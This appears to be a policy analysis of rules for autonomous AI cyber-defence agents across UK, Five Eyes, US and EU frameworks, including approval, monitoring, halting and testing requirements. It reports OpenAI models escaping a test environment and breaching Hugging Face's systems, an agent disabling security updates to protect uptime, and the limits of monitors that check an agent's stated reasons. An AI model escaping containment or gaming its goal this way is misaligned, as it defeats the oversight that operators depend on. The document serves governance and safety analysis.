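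In October, Paul J and Brad A introduced the AI chapter of the NCSC's research problem book. The unsolved problem that matters most here is how to prove that a low-risk action really is low-risk, which Chismon had raised in September. ITPro quotes him as saying that answers would give the NCSC, and the organisations it protects, the confidence to take automated defensive actions, which implies that they do not yet have it. He also warned organisations against waiting for agentic defence to protect them.

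### Money and neglected basics

The announcements do not give a budget for the Shield. The £90 million Jarvis announced in his April speech is for cyber resilience in general, including help for small and medium-sized businesses. A director at the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that public bodies and infrastructure operators may struggle to sustain the investment needed. He added that old systems and slow patching would stop most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. techUK cites the government's own estimate that about 28% of government technology is legacy.

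Other critics think the plan addresses the wrong problem. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, a company that tests clients' defences, often finds weak passwords, badly enforced multi-factor authentication and poor monitoring. He thinks attackers today are mostly breaching organisations that have failed at these basics. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to a national scanner's findings if nobody had the capacity to act on them.

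These critics work for companies that sell security products and services, so they have an interest in the argument, but the NCSC's own records support them. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's review draws on 337 incidents and concludes that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. The NCSC saw attackers use AI, but not for any new type of attack. The UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan* describes cyber risk to the public sector as "critically high".

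Departments do not necessarily have to fix every basic weakness before using an agent, since an agent could help to find some of them. But these weaknesses also affect whether the agent is safe. An agent can avoid stopping a service only if the department knows which machines the service needs. Suppose a server supports five services and the department's inventory misses one dependency in ten. If the omissions are independent, the chance that the inventory lists all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. On about two such servers in five, the agent would be deciding without knowing about at least one service it could interrupt.

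Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the plan's direction. But in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, he warns that a wrong defensive action on medical, industrial and public-sector systems can be as disruptive as the attack. He wants clear accountability for automated decisions and strong safeguards on response actions, which faster agents or a larger budget would not provide.

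### The five-nation guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also suggest first asking whether a task needs an agent.

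The guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, but nearly all its advice on permissions and approval would also suit trained policies such as the CAGE 2 defenders.

To assess reliability, the agencies want developers to test agents in scenarios based on realistic threats, including unusual cases, and to vary the agent's tools, its degree of autonomy and the presence of other agents. They also recommend testing by hired attackers and continuous evaluation. They warn that an agent may meet its goal in a harmful way, for instance by disabling security updates because reboots would reduce a server's uptime. The agencies acknowledge that test results can change with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They think these limitations can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

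To make an agent's decisions explainable, governments ask for interpretability tools, full logs, and references showing where the main parts of its answer came from. They also recommend monitors that flag differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does. Such a monitor would catch an agent that says it will block one connection and then isolates the whole server. It would not detect a false reason for an action that the agent carried out as stated.

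Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies want approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as for system resets and the deletion of critical records. The Restore action in CAGE 2 would probably count as a reset. In the experiments by Bates and colleagues, defenders restored a machine in 66 to 86 of every 100 steps. At thirty seconds a step, someone would have to approve a Restore every 35 to 45 seconds, so an agent would have to be trained quite differently to work under this rule. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies would accept approval by several agents, although agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

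The agencies want an agent to stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. This suits an agent that handles invoices better than one facing an intruder, because the intruder carries on while the agent waits. The agencies also ask for live monitoring, a way to interrupt a task, and a way to return to earlier behaviour known to be good. They recommend that an agent keep part of its function when something fails. For a defensive agent, that could mean still raising alerts but no longer isolating machines.

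The NCSC's own summary sets one stricter condition. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes its view that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, this condition would exclude almost any neural-network defender, because current methods explain single actions much better than the whole policy. The NCSC probably means enough understanding to supervise the agent, but it does not specify how much that is. Its other demand, which is easier to meet, is that an organisation settle before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

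The NCSC advises organisations to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, but it is also planning agents that make significant changes to critical networks. The two positions are compatible because the agencies present their caution as a response to immature methods and standards. But they don't define when methods would count as mature, so a department cannot tell when the restriction no longer applies.

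### Later advice from Australia and the NCSC

The five-nation guidance covers agents of every kind, but on 27 May the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice specifically for cyber defenders. Under this advice, organisations should limit autonomous response actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". AI may also run several response playbooks in parallel during simultaneous incidents. A person must approve destructive or irreversible recovery steps, such as restoring a system.

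The same advice calls for a person to approve any "state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so this conflicts with the permission for reversible actions unless approval can be given in advance. Allowing advance approval is the more sensible reading, because otherwise the agent could never contain anything by itself and the permission would be useless.

During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, reached the internet partly through a previously unknown vulnerability, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately run the evaluation without the safeguards that normally apply in deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate responded on 24 July by repeating its call for approval points, records that let people review and reverse an agent's actions, and a way to halt the agent. It still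 thought agents could greatly help defenders, provided that autonomy grew only as fast as the assurance behind it.

The NCSC followed in August with interim advice, pending formal guidance. As Professional Security summarises it, organisations should:

- decide how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk they accept, and add safeguards where a failure would exceed it;
- always run the agent in a robust sandbox, which controls what it can communicate with;
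- make its activity easy for outside organisations to identify;
- be able to halt it immediately.

A defence agent is hard to sandbox because its job is to change live machines. Its sandbox is therefore a list of the systems and commands it can reach, which is an operating envelope enforced by software. Identifying labels on agents would help where departments share services. If another department's agent caused a sign-on system to refuse connections, staff could see at once which agent was responsible and telephone its operator. The labels would have to be hard to forge, or attackers could pass off their own actions as an agent's.

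The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's criteria for government bodies require oversight either by a person in the loop, who approves actions, or by one on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Agencies must enable human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions and document who is accountable for autonomous decisions. The criteria don't specify which kind of oversight to use, but the choice largely determines whether an agent can act in time against a five-minute intrusion.

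### Defence rules in Britain and the United States

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is binding within the UK Ministry of Defence and would apply to agents from the ARCD programme if the armed forces adopted them. The directive puts into practice five principles that the ministry published in 2022, three of which are directly relevant to a defence agent. AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The relevant people must understand them to an appropriate degree, and designers must build in ways to make this possible. Human responsibility must be clear, with defined means of control throughout the system's life.

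"Demonstrably" is stronger than the wording in most guidance because it puts the burden of proof on the project. But the principles do not specify how much proof is enough, which may be why QinetiQ still listed acceptance frameworks as future work five months after the directive appeared.

The best-known American rule on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, expressly exempts autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Revised in 2023, it requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department's research agency, DARPA, funds work on cyber-defence agents, including a programme called CASTLE that trains them in realistic networks. Such programmes can produce evidence, but they don't set conditions for use.

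### US civilian agencies and industrial systems

A more relevant rule for civilian federal agencies is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a suitable fail-safe. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

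An agent that could cut off an emergency service would probably count as high-impact, because AI that controls safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is presumed high-impact under the memorandum. An agent confined to office laptops probably would not. But it could still stop emergency dispatch if one of those laptops runs a forgotten program that dispatch relies on, and the agency would have classified it as low-impact in good faith.

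Operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines, has separate guidance. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025, and the five-nation guidance refers readers to it. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, not to rely on language models for those decisions, and to use fail-safes that let equipment keep running when the AI fails. This is a strong reason to keep a defence agent on the office side of a water company's network and leave containment on the pump side to engineers.

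### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent used only to defend a power company's network against intruders is therefore probably exempt from the high-risk duties, even if it can disconnect the control room.

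The exclusion depends on the agent's purpose, regardless of which systems it can switch off and so how much harm a wrongful containment could do. The word "solely" also leaves the boundary uncertain, because an agent that restarts failed pumps as well as isolating infected machines has a second purpose and could fall within the duties. A court might read the exclusion more narrowly than its wording suggests, since a recital guides the interpretation of the articles but cannot override them. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

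The duties for an agent that counts as high-risk match the other bodies' concerns fairly closely. The provider must ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, keep logs, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Overseers must be able to stop it with a button or a similar procedure. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

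Other EU law applies whatever tool the operator uses. Under the NIS2 directive, which covers many essential services and central government bodies, an event that compromises a service's availability counts as an incident. An operator might therefore have to report a serious outage that its own agent caused.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, written for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that the EU has a governance gap because cyber security frameworks assume human adversaries and identifiable operators. They also want Europe to depend less on American models, citing a US export-control directive that, when they wrote in July, required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. This effectively disabled the models for all customers. If a department builds a defence agent on a rented model, someone outside the department can stop it. The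 department should plan for that as it would for a failed server, for example by keeping a simpler set of playbooks that run without the model.

### Demands with and without a known test

| Document | Status | Reliability | Explanation | Authority | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Shield | Plan | Safe, reliable changes at scale | "Explainable", with no standard | Limits from owners, government or regulators | No detail |
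| Five-nation guidance | Guidance | Realistic scenarios, hired attackers, continuous evaluation | Logs, sources, interpretability tools | Low-risk tasks; a person approves high-impact actions | Halt and refer when uncertain; interruption; rollback |
| Australian advice to defenders | Guidance | Check outputs against evidence | Traceable actions | Alone only if narrow, preapproved and reversible | Reversal; means to halt |
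| NCSC interim advice | Guidance | Extra safeguards where failure is intolerable | No detail | Sandbox | Immediate halt |
| JSP 936 | Binding in UK defence | Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Appropriate understanding, by design | Clear human responsibility | Defined means of control |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on civilian agencies for high-impact AI | Testing before use; monitoring | Impact assessment | Trained human overseers | Fail-safe |
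| Industrial systems principles | Guidance | Testing before use | Operators understand the AI | People keep safety decisions | Fail-safe |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027; pure cybersecurity probably exempt | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Output that users can interpret | Human oversight | Stop button or similar |

Known tests exist for most of the requirements on what the agent is allowed to do and how it can be stopped. A department can try every forbidden command from the agent's account on a copy of the network and see whether any succeeds. It can also halt the agent at random hours, time how long each halt takes, and check that the logs of an exercise are complete. It is harder to test whether a person's approval is an effective check, but the department can get a usable measure by planting mistaken proposals among correct ones and counting how many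 of the mistaken ones the person approves.

Shadow mode can test an agent's reliability by putting an upper bound on its rate of wrongful containment. There is no equivalent test for missed attacks, because real intrusions are too few and searches for a stronger attacker give only a lower bound.

An explanation can be partly tested by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the agent's action changes. The NCSC's readiness condition and JSP 936 seem to require more, that a person understands the policy well enough to predict it in unfamiliar conditions, and there is no agreed test for that. There is also no accepted way to prove "low-risk", although the five-nation guidance makes it the condition for using an agent at all.

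Even where a test exists, none of these documents appears to set a pass mark. Suppose two departments each test an agent that will run for 10,500 episodes a year, one over 300 episodes and the other over 30,000, and neither sees a serious failure. Both can truthfully report that they tested the agent before use and it did not fail. At 95% confidence, the first result is compatible with up to about 105 serious failures a year, and the second with up to about one.
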